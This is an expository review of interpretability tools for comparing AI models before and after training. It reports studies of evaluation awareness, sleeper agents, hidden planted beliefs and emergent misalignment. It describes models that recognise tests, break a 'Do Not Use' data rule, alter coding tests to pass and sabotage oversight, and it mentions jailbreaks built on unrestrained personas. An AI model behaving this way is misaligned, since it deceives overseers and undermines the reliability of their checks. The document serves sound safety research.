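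### Models with different architectures

A new model's developer can compare it with earlier checkpoints, but outsiders often have no access to them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken instead compared models from different developers, which differ in architecture and in how they divide text into tokens. They matched stretches of text with the same content and trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations.

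Even with BatchTopK, a standard crosscoder favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes precedence over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that this leaves few exclusive latents. The 500 latents most skewed towards Llama in their first comparison had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

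The dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary of latents into three parts before training. One part can read and reconstruct only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third handles both. An exclusive latent therefore has a vector of exactly zero in the other model, and the other model's reconstruction errors do not affect its training. In the main experiments, the researchers reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for exclusive use.

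On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one of the two models, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared latents. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts and some of which matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives worth accepting in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a spurious one. Whether they are worth accepting depends on how easily somebody can check thousands of latents.

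The researchers first compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of Qwen's exclusive latents concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction made Qwen produce something close to propaganda, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer. Narrower latents concerned the status of Taiwan and of Hong Kong. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism, and adding its direction turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

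The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found another latent for alignment with the party in the DeepSeek model. It also found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls whether the model refuses on copyright grounds, but not whether it can recite a protected text. Adding the latent's direction made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. When the direction was subtracted, the model stopped refusing to reproduce protected texts, but it mostly invented them and became much less coherent.

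The researchers also checked whether these latents were exclusive to one model. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the effects were. All the main latents got the highest score for exclusivity. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, the researchers also steered both models with the two main ideological latents, at several strengths on 30 prompts, and found strong effects in the latent's own model and almost none in the other. This is fairly strong evidence that the differences exist and influence behaviour. Exclusivity here means only that Llama has no matching linear direction for the party's positions; Llama could still have information about those positions.

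It is less clear how much the method discovered unaided. Earlier work on these models had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the ideological latents, though they had not known about the copyright latent. They found their examples by filtering automated descriptions for potentially concerning content and then steering. They say that most of the exclusive latents do not represent meaningful differences in behaviour, so they recommend the method only as a first step. The problem of matching sets of latents also appeared again in preliminary experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. This is a serious limitation for developers looking for a behaviour that their own fine-tuning introduced.

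### Checkpoints of a production model

Anthropic used a simpler comparison before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Researchers trained one ordinary SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage after pretraining, and checked that it reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about equally well. They then ran the same texts through an early snapshot and the final model and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had changed. Because both snapshots used the same dictionary, there were no separate decoders to compare and no latents to mislabel as exclusive to one snapshot. However, the dictionary may have no latent for something that first appeared after the snapshot it was trained on.

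The results depended heavily on the texts. On documents like those used in pretraining, hardly anything changed. On random chat questions, the large changes were mostly in latents for conversation formatting. The interesting changes appeared on "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete incriminating files unobserved. The ten latents that increased most on honeypots included several for fake or fictional content. One labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased most on two of the honeypot sets. The same lists also included latents for colons in data files and for JavaScript code.

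The researchers took the latents for fake content as a sign that the model was increasingly recognising evaluations as artificial. Its answers also mentioned being tested more often. Logit diff amplification gave further evidence. This method takes the change in each possible next token's score between an earlier model and the final one, and adds a multiple of that change to the final score. If the multiple is one, a token whose score rose from 1 to 2 gets a score of 3. The amplified model's answers mentioned being tested more often and earlier. The comparison of latents therefore supported a suspicion that staff already had and gave them directions they could use to test it.

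The researchers tested 14 directions by subtracting them while the model answered. Four were latents from the comparison of snapshots, six were latents found by other means, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts they wrote, such as descriptions of a fictional and a real scenario. On 100 honeypot prompts, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Subtracting any of the 14 directions reduced these mentions, and subtracting some of them also led the model to take misaligned actions, on up to 8–9% of prompts. Subtracting ten random latents of the same length reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result.

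The effect varied between tests. In scenarios about sabotaging research, misaligned actions rose from zero to one or a few out of 50, and in scenarios about financial crime they stayed at zero. In longer audits by another model, subtracting the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one case, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use" and acknowledged that it was breaking the rule. The researchers chose the steering strengths ad hoc to get the largest visible effect without making the output incoherent. Anthropic also cannot rule out that some of the directions combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour.

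Evaluation awareness has remained a concern in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models do, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Differences that a comparison misses

Steering can confirm that a candidate difference is real and affects behaviour, but it can't estimate how many differences the comparison missed. The KL divergence test comes closer, because it measures how much of the overall gap in predictions the latents account for. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that a crosscoder's full reconstruction closed about 60% of the gap between Gemma's base and chat versions. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to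 reconstruct also closed about 60%. The figures sum to more than 100% because the two contributions overlap, but they mean the crosscoder missed about as much information relevant to behaviour as it captured.

An SAE trained directly on the difference between the two activations, h_chat − h_base, gave better results. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30%. A version with only 2,304 latents closed 82%, so a developer with access to an earlier version of the same model should probably try this simpler tool first. However, these percentages are averages over ordinary conversations, so they barely reflect rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of ten thousand, an SAE could miss that behaviour and still close nearly 100% of the gap.

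Repeating the training can also reveal omissions. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated feature crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, varying the random seed or the share of exclusive latents. The latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and each of the narrower latents about Chinese politics in only two or three. A single run would therefore often have missed some of the differences the researchers now know about. The number of exclusive latents can't reveal such omissions, because in this design the researchers set it before training.

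Failing to find a particular kind of latent is also uninformative. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but cautions that this does not rule deception out. Dumas and colleagues therefore want to compare methods on model organisms. Other researchers have since used model organisms to test a later variant called Delta-Crosscoder and tools that read only a model's text.

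Even with a complete list of differences, developers would still have to decide which ones are unwanted, as Xiao and Aranguri did with their clusters. Dumas et al. and Jiralerspong and Bricken both suggest that model diffing might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release, but neither group tested this. The closest evidence is from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where latents for factual explanation grew stronger on prompts about sycophancy as the model became less sycophantic, but those prompts came from people who already had sycophancy in mind.

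It is harder to decide whether to suppress the latent for fake or suspicious content. A developer might reasonably call it unwanted, because test results are less reliable when a model recognises tests. But the inhibition experiments suggest that suppressing it would also make the model somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions.

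## Comparing models whose change was planted

Researchers who compare two released models don't know all the differences between them, so they cannot count the ones a tool misses. If they fine-tune one of the models themselves, they know at least one difference the tool should find. They can repeat this with several models and count how often the tool misses the change they planted.

A tool's score depends on what the researchers count as finding the change. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that cakes should bake at 450 °F. The model may now hold that belief, talk about baking more readily, and have unintended side effects. Researchers can give credit for identifying baking as the topic, or they can require the specific belief. A tool that reports only a side effect usually gets no credit, even though its report is accurate.

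### The average difference on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) tested the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a tool that needs no sparse dictionary. The tests covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty acquired a false belief, like the one about cakes, by training on made-up documents. Six learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice and became more broadly misaligned. Another six play a game in which they hint at a secret word without saying it. The last became fond of cats after training on lists of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

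The method has four steps:

1. The researchers run the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from a general corpus, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and record the activations at the middle layer.

2. At each of the five positions, they subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the texts.

3. They translate this average into tokens with a technique called Patchscope. They insert a multiple of the average into the model's activations at the end of a prompt that consists of repeated words. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever the inserted vector represents, and the researchers record the most probable next tokens.

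4. They steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to every token while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. A second language model helps them find the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent.

Averaging the differences across texts isolates the shift that fine-tuning adds on every text. If the differences on three texts are (2.1, 0.4), (1.9, −0.5) and (2.0, 0.1), their average is (2.0, 0.0). The second number varies with the text and cancels out, which leaves the constant shift in the first.

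Patchscope's top tokens included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger" for the model with a planted preference for cats, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. When the researchers steered the cat model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began with a cosy coffee for cat lovers. ADL therefore returns a direction, along with tokens and sample texts that help people interpret it.

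The researchers first gave a judge model the purpose of the fine-tuning and had it mark which of the top 20 tokens were relevant. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the type of organism.

They also tested whether the output helps an investigator who does not know the answer. An agent built on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers, but no hint about the subject. It could send a limited number of further prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had taught. A grader who had the right answer scored the description from 1 to 5. For a false belief, the description had to identify the general topic to score 2, and specific facts to score higher. For comparison, other agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the ADL results.

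| Agent's information | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% of organisms | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The last two rows are the basis for the claim that the agent with ADL was more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The second ratio is large mainly because the comparison agent almost never got the details. Even with ADL, the agent scored below 4 on about 70% of the organisms. The comparison agents did well, however, on the word-game models, whose responses openly show that they are playing a game.

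The traces were also surprisingly strong. The researchers repeated the test on five false beliefs in two models, this time comparing the fine-tuned chat model with a base model that had no chat training, so the difference between the two also included everything the model had learned in chat training. The agent's grades were not significantly different from those in the original test.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

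Minder and colleagues suspect that their model organisms make the task too easy. When every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the text. They consider this a form of overfitting.

They tested the idea by removing the constant shift. While the fine-tuned model processes a text, they replace the part of its activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part of the original model's activation:

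h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned,

where P projects a vector onto the average difference. If the average difference points along the second axis, and the activations are (2, 3) in the fine-tuned model and (1, 1) in the original, the result is (2, 1). If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting other text.

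Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models but became slightly worse in Gemma, about as much as when the researchers replaced the activation along control directions. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that any replacement from the original model would disrupt the fine-tuned model. The evidence for overfitting is good for Qwen and Llama but incomplete for Gemma.

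The researchers then made the training data less uniform by mixing up to 80,000 unrelated web texts into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding as few as 4,000 substantially weakened the traces. With 40,000, no agent reached an average grade above 2. With 80,000, the steered answers were barely more similar to the fine-tuning documents than ordinary answers were, though Patchscope still found a few relevant tokens in Qwen.

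In Llama, mixing seems to have worked partly by keeping the model from learning the false belief. Its traces fell to the baseline with the first 4,000 texts, but its belief also weakened. The belief weakened considerably less in Qwen and Gemma, so a model can learn much of what its developers planted without leaving the strong constant shift that ADL detects.

This is a serious problem for finding behaviours acquired in ordinary training. Post-training usually combines many kinds of data and several objectives, so no single theme is present throughout. When Minder and colleagues applied ADL to chat training, they found little or no readable trace. Models fine-tuned for a somewhat broader domain had weaker but still partly detectable traces.

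Averaging also makes rare behaviour hard to detect. If a behaviour changes an activation by 5 units in one text out of a thousand, it adds only 0.005 to the average. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and OpenAI's goblins both resulted from broad training, and random web text would probably have contained few contexts that triggered either.

Good results on uniform organisms are therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a production model. Failure is more informative, since a tool that misses these strong signals will probably miss fainter ones too. ADL may still be useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on one narrow kind of material, because that situation resembles the experiments.

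Even there, the average difference would be an awkward target for probe-guided training. It also appears on text unrelated to the planted behaviour, so it may not distinguish answers that show the behaviour from answers that don't.

Minder and colleagues recommend that people who build model organisms mix as much unrelated data into the training set as they can without losing the planted behaviour. They add that mixing may not remove every artefact of narrow training.

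### Small changes in next-token scores

*Diff Mining*, which shares three authors with the ADL work, takes up the diluted organisms. Instead of activations, it compares logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v after the text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original model.

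Suppose fine-tuning a model on text about cakes raises the score of "cake" as the next word after "The weather today is" from −4 to −2. The model will still write "sunny", so a reader of its answers would not notice the change. But "cake" may be among the tokens whose scores rose most. The tool lists the tokens with the largest increases at each position in a collection of texts, counts how often each token appears in these lists, and returns the most frequent ones. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and 100 tokens per position.

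The researchers scored this list much as Minder and colleagues had scored theirs. A language model judged the tokens' relevance, and an agent built on GPT-5 tried to identify the objective with and without the tokens. The tool returned more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture, from undiluted fine-tuning data to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, and the agent's descriptions received higher grades. This only partly answers the objection about uniform data, because the added text was unrelated material and the planted facts still came from documents on a single subject.

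Counting alone puts all the changes in one list. To separate them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation. They made a matrix M with one row for each context and one column for each token, kept only the largest increases, and approximated it as

M ≈ WH.

Each row of H gives the token weights for one topic, and each row of W gives the amount of each topic in one context. If "cake" and "bakery" tend to rise together in some contexts, and "script" and "code" in others, the factorisation can assign the two pairs to different topics.

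One experiment applied the method, set to return five topics, to a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained "Script", "Code", "Source" and a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely capitalised fragments from the headings of the made-up documents. The method separated the two planted subjects, but the third topic was a real difference of no obvious importance, which somebody would have to recognise and discard.

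The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer, which its developers had then trained it to hide. About a third of these beliefs had related tokens, including "Kotlin", a programming language. The planted belief was that reward models penalise nullable types, a feature of Kotlin. The token would show an investigator where to look, but not what the model believes. The researchers could also match tokens to the list of planted beliefs. Without that list, "math" or "Tech" would be a much weaker clue.

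The choice of text affected the results. Spanish or multilingual text brought out a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, but English web text did not. Mathematics problems brought out another belief, about writing probabilities as odds.

The tool takes little compute because it needs only the logits, but it returns tokens rather than a direction. It seems well suited to finding a habit like OpenAI's goblins, which consisted of using particular words. It would probably help less with a change such as sycophancy, which can be expressed in many different words.

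### Side effects that nobody planted

Bricken and colleagues had already applied sparse dictionaries to planted changes in 2024, using stage-wise model diffing. They trained an SAE on the original model, continued training it on the fine-tuned one, and tracked how its latents changed. They tested this on sleeper agents, whose trigger and harmful response they knew. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which limits its use by outside auditors, though not necessarily by developers.

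Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, tried to do without that data. Their tool, MNEME, trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of generic text, then uses decoder norms or Latent Scaling to find the latents that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened. One language model describes each of these latents from the texts that activate it most strongly, and another shortens the description to a category such as "religion". MNEME outputs these descriptions. Each latent also has a direction, but the researchers did not steer with it, and they call their evidence correlational.

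The researchers chose how to modify the models, but MNEME had to predict the side effects. This is closer to a developer's situation than identifying the subject of a fine-tuning set. In the first test, they made three models forget hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, then checked whether MNEME's categories matched the subjects on which the models now scored lower in MMLU, a general exam. Its accuracy was 92–98%, against 47% for random choices. GPT-4o, used as a baseline to guess the affected subjects from the purpose of the training, also did much worse than MNEME.

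The second test used a Qwen model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. MNEME identified the affected subjects in a harder exam with 92.2% accuracy but 63% recall, so it missed more than a third of them. To test whether it had also found the misaligned behaviour, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to match the latents' descriptions to known harmful requests and answers, then measured the overlap between the matched latents and those that fine-tuning had strengthened. MNEME scored 68.2%, and GPT-4o's guesses scored 27.9%.

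This last result is hard to interpret. MNEME's recall was also 68.2%, and its precision was 100%. All three figures are compatible only if every test case was positive. A tool that flagged everything would then have scored 100%, so the test does not measure false alarms. The harmful examples also came from people who already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

The third test used Llama 2 models that had become less safe after apparently harmless fine-tuning. On a model trained with ten examples that encouraged obedience, MNEME scored 82.2% and GPT-4o's guesses scored 37.1%. On a model trained with a common instruction dataset, MNEME scored 92.9%, slightly below the guesses' 94.1%. The paper's introduction gives lower figures, 85% for harmless fine-tuning and 50% for emergent misalignment, and doesn't explain the difference. MNEME's descriptions may be useful leads, but these tests are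 not strong evidence that it would reveal an unknown behaviour.

### A crosscoder for narrow changes

Kassem and colleagues say that MNEME still has difficulty with narrow fine-tuning, and some of them later designed a crosscoder for such cases. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders use their limited number of active latents for frequent concepts that both models share. Representing a small change that appears on only a few kinds of text does little to reduce the reconstruction error, even if the change has a large effect on behaviour.

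Suppose a token has the activation (10, 0) in the original model and (10, 1) in the fine-tuned one. A shared latent could reconstruct both as (10, 0.5). The squared errors add up to only 0.5, while the activations have squared lengths of 100 and 101, so training has little reason to use another latent for the difference. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for the difference itself:

L_Δ = ‖(h_B − h_A) − Σ fᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)‖².

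Here A is the original model and B the fine-tuned one, and the sum includes only latents reserved for differences. In the example, the true difference is (0, 1). The shared latent predicts no difference and is excluded from the sum, so the added loss is 1. A reserved latent with direction (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model and zero in the original can reduce this loss to zero. The researchers reserve 80% of the dictionary for such latents but allow fewer of them to be active at once.

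They also choose training text on which the models are likely to differ. Each model answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models then process all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model should contain more of whatever it learned. By default, they also include the fine-tuning data when they have it, which makes the task easier, but they report that leaving it out does not change the results qualitatively.

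The test covered ten organisms from the same four families as the ADL experiments. For each, the researchers took the three reserved latents weighted most strongly towards the fine-tuned model, read the texts that activated them most, and steered with them. An organism counted as solved if these steps confirmed a relevant latent. Delta-Crosscoder solved all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared latents solved six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders solved four or five (the paper's counts differ).

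Some of the steering results are persuasive. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450 °F, but endorsed the claim when the researchers added the cake latent's direction. For the word-game model, whose secret word was "gold", steering produced riddles and caution but not the word, which appeared only in the texts where the latent was strongest. For emergent misalignment, adding a direction to the original model made it misbehave, but subtracting that direction from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect in reducing misbehaviour. A direction that can produce a behaviour may therefore be less effective at removing it.

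The researchers knew what they were looking for when they decided which latents were relevant. They also gave GPT-5.2 the texts that most strongly activated the relevant latent, along with two steered answers, and asked it to infer the objective of the fine-tuning without telling it the subject. Its grades were similar to the best published grades for ADL on misalignment and false beliefs, matched ADL's perfect grade on the word game, and were lower on the preference for cats. This is a fairer test of the output, but the researchers had already selected the latent.

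False alarms seem manageable. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama, every reserved latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. With real differences, usually only the top-ranked latent affected the behaviour and the other two did nothing, but checking three candidates takes little work. (The paper also uses "false positive" for an organism on which a method finds nothing, which is really a miss.)

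Delta-Crosscoder returns directions with evidence of a causal effect, so it comes closer than the other tools here to providing what probe-guided training needs. But its model organisms are open to the same objection as ADL's. Its perfect score was on narrowly fine-tuned models, and a model trained on many things at once could have hundreds of latents weighted towards the new version.

### Tools that read only the answers

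Developers might not need access to models' internals if they could compare what two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two ways of doing this, using answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software clusters similar observations, and the language model summarises each cluster in a sentence. In the second, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processes the answers. This method selects the latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and a language model turns them into sentences. The SAE belongs to the reader, so neither method uses the internals of the models being compared.

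The researchers scored each sentence on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge model read both answers and chose the one that showed the described behaviour more strongly, or neither. A sentence's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chose an answer, and its accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the sentence's prediction. Three other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each sentence was.

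Both methods found the misalignment in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The first method described the model's advice as unethical, dangerous or harmful. This description was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts), while the finding that the model's answers had become shorter had a frequency of 82.6%. A developer who sorted the findings by frequency would see the harmless change in length well before the dangerous advice. Sorting by interest would not reliably help either, because the raters gave the first method's description 2.67 out of 5 but gave 4.33 to one of the SAE method's descriptions of the same tendency.

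The text-only comparison agents in the ADL experiments could send at most 50 prompts of their own. A behaviour with a frequency of 3.4% would appear about twice in the answers to 50 random prompts. ADL's advantage might shrink if these agents could read a thousand pairs of answers.

The researchers also investigated why both methods had missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman. The assumption did appear when they asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. When the researchers collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from each model, both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. The text therefore contained almost nothing for either method to find. The researchers think a tool with internal access could plausibly have found the assumption,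 but they did not test one. Such a test would require running tools with and without internal access on the same hidden behaviours, as in the blind tests of AuditBench.

The last comparison used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with no planted change. Both methods found that the newer version used more structured formatting, and the researchers confirmed this by counting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The average accuracy of the sentences was above 87% for both methods on the planted organisms, but on the Gemini versions it fell to 63.4% for the first method and 72.3% for the SAE method. The researchers suggest that differences between real versions are subtler or depend more on context, which would also be expected if the objection to narrow organisms is right.

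## Emergent misalignment: discovery followed by a causal test

Most planted changes are easy to guess from the fine-tuning data. A tool that recovers the subject of the cake documents, for example, has identified much of the planted change. In emergent misalignment, the data contains a narrow fault, such as insecure code, but the fine-tuned model gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A tool that reported "insecure code" would describe the data correctly but miss the behaviour that matters. Emergent misalignment is therefore a fairly natural test of discovery, and several groups have also used steering to check whether the directions they found cause the behaviour.

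### The original finding

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. When they then gave the model prompts unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reuses 44 of these prompts, which range from "hey I feel bored" to a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

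The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on a set of 48 they had registered in advance. A developer who did not know about the behaviour would have had no basis for selecting those eight.

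Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same vulnerable code, but with requests that said it was for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. This result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions, a judge model rated 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned after the original version and 4.5–8.0% after the security-course version.

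### From two million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (ICLR 2026) first checked whether emergent misalignment was specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A GPT-4o grader rated how evil each model's answers to the 44 prompts were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the share of answers rated 4 or 5. The score was 17.7% for the model fine-tuned on insecure code and 61.5% for the one fine-tuned on subtly wrong health advice.

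They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and left it unchanged afterwards. As in Anthropic's comparison of Claude snapshots, they measured how much each latent's average strength changed, in this case between the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. Each latent is numbered by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

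To test causation, the researchers then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at a fixed strength, and the grader scored the answers. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, tried a range of strengths for each, and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. This left a final set of ten.

Latent #10 had the strongest effect. Adding its direction raised the original GPT-4o's misalignment score from zero to 57%, comparable to the 56–71% produced by fine-tuning on wrong advice. With the weakest of the ten latents, the score reached only 6%. Subtracting latent #10's direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

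In pretraining documents, latent #10 is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. In logs of real conversations, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to abandon its rules. It is especially active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestrained character, which it distinguishes from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastically bad advice.

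These texts suggest an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to write as many different characters, some of whom would give bad advice. Strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more probable. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by steering the original model with latent #10 and measuring its loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice, so activating the latent helps the model fit the bad data even before its weights change.

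The latent does not account for all of the behaviour. On a broader set of tests, steering GPT-4o with it led the model to recommend illegal acts in 54% of cases but never to give factually wrong answers. The models trained on wrong advice were factually wrong in 61–92% of cases. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. A developer who suppressed only this latent might therefore stop the criminal suggestions but not the false statements.

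### An early warning from a known latent

The rise in latent #10 separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. It also appeared at a lower proportion of incorrect examples than the misalignment evaluation needed to detect a problem. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. The latent rose substantially when 5% of the examples were incorrect, but the evaluation showed mild misalignment only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

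They obtained a more surprising result with a version of GPT-4o trained on coding answers that cheat, for example by altering the tests that check them. This model scored zero on the misalignment evaluation, yet latent #10 was more active in it than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of scenarios, compared with 22.9% for the comparison model. The latent's higher activity was thus a hint of a different kind of misbehaviour from the one that had led the researchers to it.

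The warning depends on a latent that the researchers already knew to be harmful, so a developer has to find one such case before the latent can help with the next. It can also miss harmful behaviour. Some versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written text gave harmful and partly incoherent answers with little activity in latent #10. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, but a developer relying on the latent would still have had no warning of it.

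### Where knowledge of the behaviour enters

The search combines stages that need no labels with stages that depend on knowing what misalignment looks like.

| Stage | What the researchers used | Does it require knowledge of the misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the SAE | Activations of the base model on ordinary text | No |
| Choosing models to compare | Nine fine-tuned models that had scored as misaligned | Yes, though one such model is enough |
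| Ranking the latents | 44 prompts that bring out misaligned answers | Yes, but the fine-tuning data can replace them |
| Reducing 1,000 latents to ten | A grader with a rubric for evil answers | Yes |
| Naming the latents | Texts on which each latent is strongest | No |

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ranking would work with 100 examples from each fine-tuning set instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent dropped from 10th to 58th place, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the final ten latents fell out of the top 1,000. Someone who read the texts behind the first hundred latents would have found the toxic persona and the three sarcasm latents, and might well have become suspicious, but would have had to dismiss most of the others. The test was also somewhat generous to the method, because the ranking averaged over nine sets of bad data.

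They had no such substitute for the grader, and say they do not know how an unsupervised version of that step would perform. How much this matters depends on how specific the grader's instructions are. The rubric covers behaviours such as endorsing murder, making racist statements and fantasising about control over people. It does not depend on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a developer could write it in advance and apply it to every new model. The search could then find an unsuspected cause of malicious behaviour, but not a behaviour outside the rubric, such as OpenAI's goblins, because steering with the responsible latent would not change the score.

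Wang and colleagues also point out that this was an easy case. They already knew the behaviour, and the grader could recognise it without much sampling. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which probably made the change unusually easy to find, as with the ADL organisms.

### Attribution within a single model

A latent's activation can rise sharply without the latent causing the behaviour, and measuring the rise requires a second model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) address both problems in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* by comparing good and bad answers from a single model.

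They start with a prompt that sometimes leads to a misaligned answer and sometimes to an acceptable one, and they collect one of each. For each latent, they ask how much less probable the misaligned answer would become if the activation's component along the latent's direction d returned to its average value. Testing this separately for two million latents would take too long, so they estimate it from the gradient g, which measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activation h at a token of the prompt:

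δ = −(g·d) × ((h − h̄)·d),

where h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. A high loss means that the model gives the answer a low probability. Suppose the activation extends 3 units along d and the average extends 1. If the gradient along d is −0.5 for the misaligned answer, then δ = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so returning the component to its average would raise the loss by about 1. If the gradient is 0.25 for the acceptable answer to the same prompt, δ is −0.5. The difference of 1.5 is the latent's score on this token, and the researchers average such scores over tokens, prompts and pairs of answers. The estimate is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the two values.

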